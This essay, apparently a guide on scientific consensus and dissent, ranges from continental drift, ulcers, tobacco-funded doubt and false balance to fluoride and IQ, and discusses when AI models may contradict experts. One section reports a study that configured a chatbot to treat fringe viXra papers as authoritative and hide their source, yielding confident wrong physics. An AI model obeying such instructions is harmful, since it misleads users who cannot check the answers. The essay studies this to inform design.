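Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, arguing that the continents had once been joined. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and matching rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic, including fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean. But Wegener could not adequately explain how continents move, and physicists calculated that the forces he suggested were far too weak. He also believed that Greenland was drifting west by many metres a year, which was hundreds of times too fast. A careful geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought the idea promising but unproven, though those who dismissed it outright were too confident.

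The decisive evidence came from magnetism. In the 1950s physicists used the magnetism of old rocks to show that continents had moved relative to one another. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor as a record of new crust spreading from undersea ridges. The majority of Earth scientists had been wrong for about fifty years, but most accepted that continents move by the end of the 1960s, within about five years of getting strong evidence.

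From the mid-1950s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. Miller gives several separate reasons why this mistake lasted. Eddy Palmer, a prominent specialist, had reported in 1954 that he found no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from medicines that patients had to keep taking than they would have from one course of antibiotics. People with quite different motives can therefore make the same error.

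In 1984 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, reported in *The Lancet* that they had found curved bacteria in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers and in 18 of 22 with gastric ulcers. This did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged, and many healthy people carry them. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Better evidence came from a trial that he and his colleagues published in 1988, in which ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21 per cent of those who no longer did. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, ten years after the first full report and six years after the trial. That was slow for patients in pain, but it was well within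 the two doctors' careers.

**Airborne COVID-19.** In the spring of 2020, aerosol researchers disputed the World Health Organization's position on how the virus spread. They could point to a choir outbreak in Washington State and to a restaurant in Guangzhou where, in January, one diner had apparently infected people at neighbouring tables without close contact. But nobody had yet shown that the air of an ordinary room carried enough live virus to infect people. Many infection-control doctors also believed that only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres stay in the air, but physicists knew that much larger ones can float long enough for people nearby to inhale them.

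The WHO accepted in July 2020 that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and acknowledged such spread more plainly in 2021. Opinion moved faster than in the other two cases, but the delay may have done more harm because people were choosing every day between opening a window and wiping down their shopping. A survey of doctors alone could have shown strong agreement because it would have excluded the physicists.

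### The dissents that failed

We can't infer much from these three cases about how likely the next dissenter is to be right. Dissenters would be worth taking seriously if three out of ten serious dissents had succeeded, but not if only three out of ten thousand had. Nobody has a complete list of serious dissents. Historians write books about Wegener, while most failed dissenters are forgotten.

Some failed claims looked respectable at first. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported in *Nature* that an antibody solution still had a biological effect after he had diluted it until no antibody should have remained, a result homeopaths welcomed. The journal sent investigators, who had his laboratory repeat the work without knowing which tubes had held the antibody, and the effect disappeared.

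Peter Duesberg was a distinguished virologist at Berkeley when he argued in 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He could correctly point out that researchers did not yet fully understand how the virus destroyed the immune system. In the mid-1990s, combinations of drugs that block HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS, which is very hard to explain if the virus is harmless. But South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took the dissenters seriously, and his government delayed providing the drugs. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths. An assistant that cites Marshall as a reason to take a dissenter seriously should be just as ready to mention Duesberg.

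### Medical practices that failed their tests

Researchers have tried to count the majority's mistakes in medicine. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues went through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 (40 per cent), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse. Another 138 (38 per cent) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

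One of these reversals concerned an operation in which surgeons washed out or scraped arthritic knees through small cuts. In a trial published in 2002, 180 patients had either the real operation or a sham one in which the surgeon only made the cuts. The real operation relieved pain no better than the sham.

Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) looked at more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, about 13 per cent. Their figure is lower than Prasad's 40 per cent mainly because they divided by all the trials, including those of new treatments, while Prasad counted only tests of existing practices.

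Neither figure measures the chance that a doctor's advice is wrong, let alone the chance that a scientific consensus is. Researchers tend to test established practices they already doubt, not ones like setting broken legs. Editors at leading journals favor surprising results, so they may publish more reversals than confirmations. And many of the reversed practices never had much evidence behind them. Surgeons had seen patients improve after knee operations, but without a comparison group they could not separate the effect of surgery from the effects of rest, time and patients' hopes. A thousand surgeons relying on that experience would all share the same flaw, much like the correlated experts in the arithmetic.

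An assistant can use this record to grade medical advice. If doctors agree on a treatment because several good trials support it, the assistant can state the benefit firmly. If they agree mainly because the treatment seems to make sense, the assistant should say that few trials have tested it.

### Whether a present consensus will last

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had explained a good deal in their day but that scientists now reject. They included the theories of caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat, and the ether, through which light was supposed to travel. Others have used such lists to support an argument called the *pessimistic induction*, which holds that if so many successful theories of the past were false, present ones will probably turn out to be false too.

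Peter Vickers accepts that scientists have often been wrong, but denies that this casts doubt on every current consensus. He argues that no claim has been overturned after meeting his standard of 95 per cent agreement in a large and diverse community. Caloric theory did not meet this standard, because the chemists who accepted it formed a small community, and Miller notes that some of them treated caloric only as a useful device. The rejection of continental drift probably did not meet it either, since drift had serious supporters in South Africa and Europe.

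This is a good reply for claims such as that viruses cause colds or that the Earth is billions of years old. But large, international scientific communities are mostly a product of the last century, so Vickers has a short record to rely on. His standard could also become circular. The incorrect count of 48 human chromosomes was in textbooks around the world for decades. Vickers can rightly say that few scientists had checked the number properly, but someone judging by agreement alone in 1950 might not have known that. So the evidence behind a consensus matters even when the agreement is nearly complete.

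The pessimistic induction also weakens some kinds of claim more than others. Physicists may well replace their deepest theories of matter, but they are very unlikely to find that water is not made of hydrogen and oxygen. An assistant that answers a chemistry question with "science has been wrong before" gives a reason that would count equally against every scientific finding.

### Manufactured dissent

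Although a majority can share a bias, a minority view can also exist because somebody pays for it. By 1953 researchers in Britain and the United States had found that lung-cancer patients were much more likely than others to be heavy smokers, and that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. That December the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, denying that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to fund research. An internal tobacco industry memo of 1969 described the strategy as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

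Paid dissent can look like ordinary disagreement in the literature. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75. An assistant that only counted the articles would have reported that more than a third found no harm, and a user would reasonably have concluded that experts were divided.

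The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent damages research when four conditions hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences
- the dissenting research breaks established standards
- it guards against *producer risk* (the cost to companies if regulators restrict a harmless product) at the expense of *public risk* (the harm to people if a dangerous product stays on sale)
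- the two risks fall mostly on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. Biddle and Leuschner wrote mainly about climate science, where researchers have spent time answering the same poor objections repeatedly and have sometimes become reluctant to publish alarming results.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that such criteria can't reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Competent scientists disagree about methods and about how much risk is acceptable, so a majority could accuse honest critics of breaking its standards. They also think attacking dissenters does little for public trust, which depends more on whether scientists and institutions deserve it.

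The dispute over airborne COVID-19 partly supports Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. Some infection-control specialists wanted direct proof that patients had caught the virus through the air, and could have said that physicists' models fell below the standards of medicine. The condition about standards, used alone, would then have counted against the physicists, who were right. The full set would not have, because the physicists were not protecting a company at the public's expense. The conditions are therefore more useful together than singly, but someone still has to judge whether each is met, and a majority whose view is being challenged is badly placed to do so.

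An assistant should scrutinize funding equally on both sides. In the dispute over GM food, the companies had an interest in the consensus, so the publicly funded feeding studies in Europe were especially valuable. Funding is a good reason to look for independent results and to count ten studies from one sponsor as fewer than ten, but it can't show that an argument is wrong. If a user cites an industry-funded review of passive smoking, the assistant should mention who paid for it and then explain what independent studies of non-smokers who lived with smokers found.

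## When a model has its own reasons to disagree with experts

In 2026 language models refuted several claims that specialists had believed for years, and specialists began proposing replacements within weeks. The cases come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where readers can check an argument without trusting whoever produced it. These cases are the strongest evidence that a model may sometimes be right to follow its own reasoning when experts disagree with it.

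### What the models refuted

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. For *n* points, the standard algorithms take about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight savings, which left the exponents 2 and 3 unchanged. Under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no algorithm could lower these exponents, and researchers used the hypotheses to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

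The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down the case for both hypotheses about two years before they were disproved, and later published the text on the blog Computational Complexity, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch called the hypotheses "widely believed". The main reason was that many people had failed to find faster algorithms, which Gasarch noted was not mathematical evidence, and most of the other reasons were opinions.

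*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves both hypotheses by solving 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and APSP in about *n*^2.9995. The idea came from an internal Anthropic model. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead produced a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session with no human input.

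The algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Coppersmith's method splits one large multiplication into a tree of smaller ones and computes the whole answer. 3SUM and APSP need only some entries of that answer, so the new algorithm skips every branch that contributes to none of them. The hard part is proving that it skips enough branches to matter. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas, starting from other formulas, without success. They simplified and strengthened the model's argument, and Anthropic then used a model to certify the main results in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

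The Jacobian conjecture was an open question rather than a consensus. It dates from 1939 and concerns functions that turn a few complex numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a function never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. Mathematicians had published several proofs that turned out to be wrong.

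On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X. The post was so casual that its text became a headline, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Alpöge had found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao gives it in full on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With *x*, *y* and *z* for the three variables, the function has these components:

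$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

The function sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For example, the last component for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Another short calculation shows that the function meets the conjecture's condition everywhere.

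Finding the function was much harder than checking it. Tao counts 1,299 equations that must hold at once, compared with 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree, so a blind search would almost certainly have missed it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the function with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared the same day. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

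### Why one calculation can outweigh a field

A single example disproves a claim that no function or algorithm of a certain kind exists. If the Jacobian conjecture were true, no function that meets its condition could map three points to the same point. Correctly verifying that a function does both therefore reduces the conjecture's probability to zero, however confident anyone was beforehand. The experts' confidence in the 3SUM hypothesis rested mostly on failed searches for a faster algorithm, which are no longer evidence for the hypothesis once a search succeeds.

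Even so, a refutation may change less than it seems to. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the algorithm's hidden constants as enormous. An assistant should still give the textbook method to a programmer who asks how to solve 3SUM.

Refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute every belief that depended on it. Researchers had argued from the 3SUM hypothesis that no algorithm could quickly tell whether three of *n* points lie on a line. The hypothesis has been refuted, but nobody has found a faster algorithm for the points problem, so an assistant should now call that question open. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one, that no algorithm gets below an exponent of 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one. Gasarch's post also reports that an OpenAI result refuted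 a third popular assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, and that a fourth, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true.

No calculation could settle the dispute over ultra-processed food in this way. Suppose such food had no effect on diabetes, but 60 per cent of the people who ate the most of it and 20 per cent of those who ate the least had some other habit that doubled their risk. The heaviest eaters would then develop diabetes a third more often (1.6/1.2), which is within the range of 13 to 80 per cent that Guasti and colleagues found. A model can't rule out such a habit by reasoning alone, because that requires data on how the participants lived, which the researchers may not have recorded.

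A model's reading of such studies can therefore shift the odds only modestly. If experts think a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true and a model's analysis justifies tripling the odds, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, so even someone who trusted the analysis completely would still have good reason to side with the experts.

### Models that rely on fringe papers

Model-written arguments can also be fluent and wrong. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two topics in physics, the fine structure constant and gravitational waves. The fine structure constant is a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it but have no theory that predicts its value. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime that the LIGO detectors first recorded in 2015.

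Physicists spent about ten hours per topic choosing ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. The team uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.1, without retraining the model. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

Experts then marked the answers out of ten. Standard ChatGPT scored 6 to 10 on all six questions about gravitational waves, while the fringe version scored 2 or less. The fringe version accepted that LIGO had detected real signals but explained them as oscillations in the vacuum or in field strength, not as ripples in spacetime. Both markers gave it 0 for deriving the fine structure constant from the geometry of packed spheres. The non-physicists on the team said they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones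 without help.

Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks this shows that models lack the physicists' knowledge of what *not* to read. Physicists learn this largely face to face, by finding out whose work their colleagues trust, so they can dismiss most fringe papers without much thought. On his account, a model usually gives the mainstream answer only because mainstream writing dominates the internet.

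The experiment doesn't test that argument directly, because the model had instructions not to make the comparison that would have exposed the papers. It shows that someone can easily configure an assistant to mislead people, but not whether a model free to judge the papers would have believed them.

The team also asked several standard models to write up a false story, in which LIGO detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars can't be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. Shortly before such objects merge, the frequency of their waves is roughly 4,400 hertz divided by their total mass in solar masses. For this pair that gives about 4 hertz, a frequency at which ground vibrations swamp LIGO's signal. Published work covers both the mass limit and LIGO's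 frequency limit, but the models failed to apply that knowledge, a weakness that better reasoning could fix.

A model can sometimes reject fringe work on its merits too. Several of the viXra papers build the fine structure constant out of numbers such as π, *e* and the golden ratio. Raising those three numbers, along with 2 and 3, to whole-number powers from −5 to 5 and multiplying the results gives about 161,000 products. By a rough estimate, one or two of them will come within one part in 10,000 of the constant's inverse by luck. Readers don't need training in physics to follow this reason for distrusting a close match.

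OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis makes it difficult to argue that they only repeat what most of their training text says, because that text overwhelmingly treated 3SUM as hard. But refuting the hypothesis did not require knowing whom to trust. Collins's argument still applies when the evidence is other people's measurements, because a better model trained on the same text would not learn which laboratories specialists privately distrust. Greater ability would not necessarily protect a model from instructions like the team's either, since able models also follow instructions well.

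### Why other models add little confirmation

A user who doubts a model's verdict learns very little by asking the same model again, because every copy has learned the same mistakes. Even if chance variation lowered the correlation between the errors of different runs to 0.9, a million runs would be equivalent to only about 1.1 independent opinions under Kish's formula.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which explains part of the overlap. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even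 when the models came from different companies.

Later measurements gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent opinions. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question.

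A majority vote among models can discard a right answer that one of them found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. So on about one question in seven, some model had the right answer and the majority did not, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

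Choosing less similar models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how similarly 38 models write by testing how much better a program compressed two models' texts together than separately. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance, but the excess was only about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share few mistakes with small open ones. But a panel of six leading models and five small ones beat the trio from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on only one of two sets of questions, and did worse on the other.

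When several assistants reject an expert view, a user should count this as little more than one opinion. The same is true when they all support the experts, since they learned largely from what the experts wrote. Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle are a much better second check on a model's proof because they apply fixed rules instead of relying on a sense of plausibility that another model might share.

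### Three rules for disagreeing

Developers could tell a model always to follow the expert consensus, or to follow its own estimate whenever the two differ. They could also let it depart openly from the consensus only when the reader can check the reason, and otherwise have it report both the experts' conclusion and its own.

Suppose experts are right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 questions, with the experts right on 95 and the model right on 45. Suppose also that the model can give a checkable reason for its answer in 15 of the 45 cases where it is right, and in none of the 95 where it is wrong.

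| Rule | Right answers out of 1,000 | Times the model wrongly overrules the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Never depart | 950 | 0 |
| Depart whenever the estimate differs | 900 | 95 |
| Depart on checkable reasons, otherwise report both and lead with the experts | 965 | 0 |

If the model reports both verdicts, users can also see which expert claims are less likely to be right. With these figures, the experts are right more than 99 per cent of the time when the model agrees with them, but only 76 per cent of the time on the 125 disagreements that nobody can check. Users can't see this difference if the model always sides with the consensus. The real difference would be smaller, because a model that learned from experts makes some of the same mistakes.

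The advantage of checkable reasons disappears if the checks are loose. If one in five of the model's 95 mistaken arguments also passed, the model would wrongly overrule the experts 19 times and correct them 15 times. The reader therefore needs more than a persuasive argument. They need something that would visibly fail if the model were wrong, such as three points to substitute into a function or a proof that Lean accepts. In medicine, the model might point to a table whose totals don't add up, or to patient records that appear twice in a trial's data. Such a flaw would justify telling the user to disregard that trial, but it would not show whether the drug works.

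A model that never departs from expert consensus is the most predictable, but it may defer to a consensus that no longer exists. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that soon after Alpöge announced the counterexample, a blogger asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before it. Claude answered that the premise was wrong and that nobody had found a counterexample. The blogger was right, and Claude's training text was out of date. A search would have prevented the error, as would checking the function itself if the blogger had pasted it in.

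If models became more reliable than experts, the best rule would be to follow the model's own estimate. With the same experts and a model that was right on 980 questions, the model would be right in 49 of 68 disagreements. But its developers could know this only from a record of past disagreements that later evidence had settled. Until a field has such a record, a model's confidence in its own reading is a poor guide to whether it is right. Mathematicians can build one quickly, because a proof can settle a question within days, but nutrition researchers may wait decades.

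For now, requiring a checkable reason is the best of the three rules. It is a stricter version of the "good reason" that Claude should have, under Anthropic's constitution, before disagreeing with experts. Readers don't have to check the reason themselves. Most people can't read a Lean proof, but they can find out whether someone independent has run it.

The rule works best when applied to each claim separately. In April 2020 an assistant could have openly disputed the view of many infection-control doctors that only particles up to 5 micrometres across stay in the air. A droplet 10 micrometres across falls through still air at about 3 millimetres a second, so it takes around eight minutes to fall 1.5 metres, and anyone with a physics textbook can repeat the calculation. But judging whether people were catching COVID-19 through the air required evidence from outbreaks that investigators were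 still tracing. The assistant should have reported that the World Health Organization ruled out airborne spread, that the assistant itself thought the evidence made such spread likely, and that the user had no simple way to check this judgment.

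## Writing the answer: proportion, attribution and tone

An assistant can judge a scientific question correctly and still mislead the user by how it presents the answer. Reporters have had this problem for decades. Researchers have counted how often newspapers give two sides of a scientific question and tested what readers conclude when they see both.

### Newspapers and global warming

According to Space Daily, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined coverage of the causes of global warming in 636 articles published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. In 52.7 per cent of the articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to the warming and the view that its causes are entirely natural. The Boykoffs argued that this balance was itself a bias, because most climate scientists agreed that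 humans contributed. Their argument is stronger for the later articles, because the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995.

Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the Boykoffs' paper confused scientific findings with what people should do about them. The Boykoffs also faulted newspapers for giving several views on whether governments should take "mandatory and immediate action". What people should do depends on costs and values as well as the science, so an assistant should keep the scientific question separate from the policy question.

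### What readers take from two opposing experts

A count of articles can't show what readers concluded from them. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested readers' conclusions under conditions that should have protected them from being misled. All participants saw how many experts held each view. Some also saw one short comment from each side and knew how the researcher had chosen the comments.

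In the first three experiments, with 195, 300 and 301 people, the experts were film critics. Participants learned how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review, and then estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Critics had mostly praised five films and were divided over the other five. People who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, the largest coming from the experiment that made people read each excerpt by asking them to rate it. Even there, the average estimate for the praised films fell only from 89 to 84, but people's general impression of how much the critics agreed fell by about a standard deviation.

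The fourth experiment used real votes from a panel of economists. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2 per cent disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with the percentages. Adding a comment from each side made the economists seem less united on the statements that nearly all of them accepted, but made little difference on the divided ones. On the widely accepted statements, it also made participants less willing to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects were modest, accounting for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

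Koehler suggests several possible causes. Readers may not discount a comment enough even when they know someone picked it for being unusual. They may divide opinion into two camps and move towards the middle, or the conflict may make them less sure. The participants were Americans recruited online, and none of the topics was scientific, so the effect on a question about vaccines could be larger or smaller.

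In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agreed, even when they also read a mainstream view, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. But as Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes, people gave the contrarian less weight if they also read a *weight-of-evidence statement* describing where most experts stand.

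Such a statement therefore helps, but the comments still affected Koehler's readers even though they had the exact numbers. When one side has very little support, an assistant should usually summarise the dissent instead of pairing a quotation from each side.

### Too much dissent and too little scrutiny

The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, published an assessment by the geneticist Steve Jones in its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). Jones praises most of the BBC's science coverage but finds that news programmes sometimes applied impartiality too rigidly. He imagines a mathematician who announces that 2 + 2 = 4, an activist who insists on 5, and a presenter who concludes that the answer is "something like 4.5".

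His real examples include the scare over the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). A survey at its height found that most people thought the evidence was equal because the media gave each side equal time, although experts had by then thoroughly discredited the supposed link with autism. In June 2010 the radio programme *Today* followed a report on genetically modified potatoes with a campaigner from Friends of the Earth. She got more time than the researcher, and nobody challenged what Jones considered a series of inaccurate claims. He wanted the BBC to keep airing criticism of the crops, but scientists worried about genes spreading to other species, or economists who disagreed about the effects on poor farmers, could have given listeners a better argument.

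Imperial College London analysed the BBC's output for the same review and found a different fault. Only one in eight broadcast items about new research included a comment from a scientist unconnected with the work (*BBC science coverage*, 2011). In one case, *Today* presenters tried out a new dementia test on air but never asked about its false-positive rate, which turned out to be high. The BBC was thus giving weak critics too much room on settled questions and giving new findings too little scrutiny. An assistant could easily make both mistakes, since a press release about a single study often sounds as confident as a textbook.

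### Whether stating the consensus changes minds

If balanced quotations make experts seem divided, stating that they agree might correct the impression. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and a third read a control message. Beforehand, participants estimated the first figure at about 85 per cent on average.

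The table compares the first group with the third. The last column gives the percentage of the control group that an average reader of the 97 per cent message would exceed, so 50 would mean the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Percentage of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54 |
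| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed, but barely changed their own beliefs. There was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action, and adding the 88 per cent figure made no useful difference. People on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others, mainly because they started further from the truth. The sample was not typical of the 27 countries, since 68 per cent of participants had a university degree and the researchers recruited through social media. Many participants probably accepted climate change already, which left little room for their beliefs to change.

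The gap between the first row and the others also fits an obvious objection to such messages, that they give no reasons and so have to be taken on trust. Someone can accept that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and still conclude that they are wrong. Jones made a similar point about astrology. After the physicist Brian Cox called it "a load of rubbish" on television, viewers complained, and the BBC replied that the remark reflected Cox's belief that the evidence was insufficient. Jones thought this reply was foolish, because astrology fails on four centuries of evidence, regardless of what Cox believes.

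Some evidence suggests that reasons can persuade people. In 2016 Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported that a 400-word explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat increased Americans' acceptance of human-caused warming. But most users can't weigh a whole literature, and a single reason may sound convincing even if it isn't typical of the evidence. They can learn from the consensus that specialists have examined the rest. An assistant should therefore give both the extent of agreement and at least one reason the user can follow. An answer that changes users' beliefs but not their politics has not failed, because its purpose was to inform them.

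### Choices in composing an answer

The model should answer the user's question first, mainly because many people read only the opening lines, and they should still get the verdict and its most important qualification. The experimental support for this order is thin. In Koehler's economics experiment, people were readier to base policy on the panel's view when the agreeing economist's comment came first (3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87), but the order did not affect how much agreement they perceived.

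The assistant should state settled claims without attribution, as Wikipedia's articles do, and for other claims say who concluded what. Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* quotes the newspaper as writing that there is "no credible scientific challenge" to evolution.

It is harder to decide whether to mention dissent that the user didn't ask about. Koehler's and Imundo's results show that mentioning it can make a strong consensus look weaker, so a model should have a reason to bring it up. One good reason is that competent researchers defend the view and it could change what the user believes or does. The case for airborne transmission of COVID-19 met that test in April 2020, unlike the claim that the Earth is flat. Another good reason is that the user has probably heard the claim already. A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine is safe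 may well be thinking of autism, and an answer that doesn't mention it won't reassure them.

When the assistant describes a dissenting view, it should give the best argument for it, in terms its defenders would accept, and then explain why most researchers are unconvinced. It should look for that argument in the work of the most competent defender, who is often not the most famous. If there is no good argument, it should say so. It should criticise the claim and not its supporters' intelligence or motives, unless their interests help to explain the evidence, as with tobacco companies.

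An assistant should word its confidence carefully. "There is no evidence of harm" can mean that large studies looked for harm and found none, or that nobody has looked, and the assistant should say which. Words such as "likely" are also vague. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues reported that readers took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean considerably less than its official 90 per cent or more. Printing the number beside the phrase helped. An assistant should do the same when it has a properly calculated number. Otherwise it should use plain words and say exactly which claim they apply to.

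Finally, on an unsettled question the assistant should name a finding that would change its verdict. The user can then see what the verdict depends on and more easily judge whether the next headline matters. Saying "more research is needed" is less useful because it is true of almost everything. The assistant can leave this out on a settled question like the age of the Earth, since no single finding is likely to change the answer.

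### Fluoride and children's IQ

Fluoride helps prevent tooth decay, and many American water systems add it. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre. The World Health Organization's guideline value is 1.5, and the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces a limit of 4. Groundwater that naturally contains more than 1.5 milligrams per litre serves more than 2.9 million people in the United States, according to *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025). "Does fluoride in drinking water lower children's IQ?" is therefore at least two questions, one about 0.7 milligrams per litre and one about much higher levels.

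In August 2024, the National Toxicology Program, a US federal programme that assesses chemicals, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposures above 1.5 milligrams per litre are associated with lower IQ in children. It had too little data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect on IQ.

Taylor and colleagues then published a statistical summary of 74 studies in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Forty-five came from China and none from the United States, and the reviewers rated 52 at high risk of bias. In the 59 studies that compared groups of children, those with more exposure scored about 7 IQ points lower (0.45 standard deviations). In the 12 of those studies with a lower risk of bias, the gap was about 3 points.

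The reviewers also estimated how IQ changed with the amount of fluoride in the water, first using all the data and then only the lower concentrations. The table shows their results, converted to IQ points per extra milligram per litre, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Fluoride in water (mg/L) | All studies | Children | Better studies only | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | −2.3 (−3.0 to −1.7) | 12,487 | −3.2 (−5.0 to −1.4) | 5,066 |
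| Below 4 | −3.3 (−4.1 to −2.6) | 9,554 | −3.5 (−5.1 to −1.7) | 4,962 |
| Below 2 | −2.7 (−6.0 to 0.5) | 3,682 | −5.0 (−8.0 to −2.0) | 1,632 |
| Below 1.5 | 0.8 (−5.4 to 6.8) | 2,832 | −4.8 (−13.7 to 3.9) | 879 |

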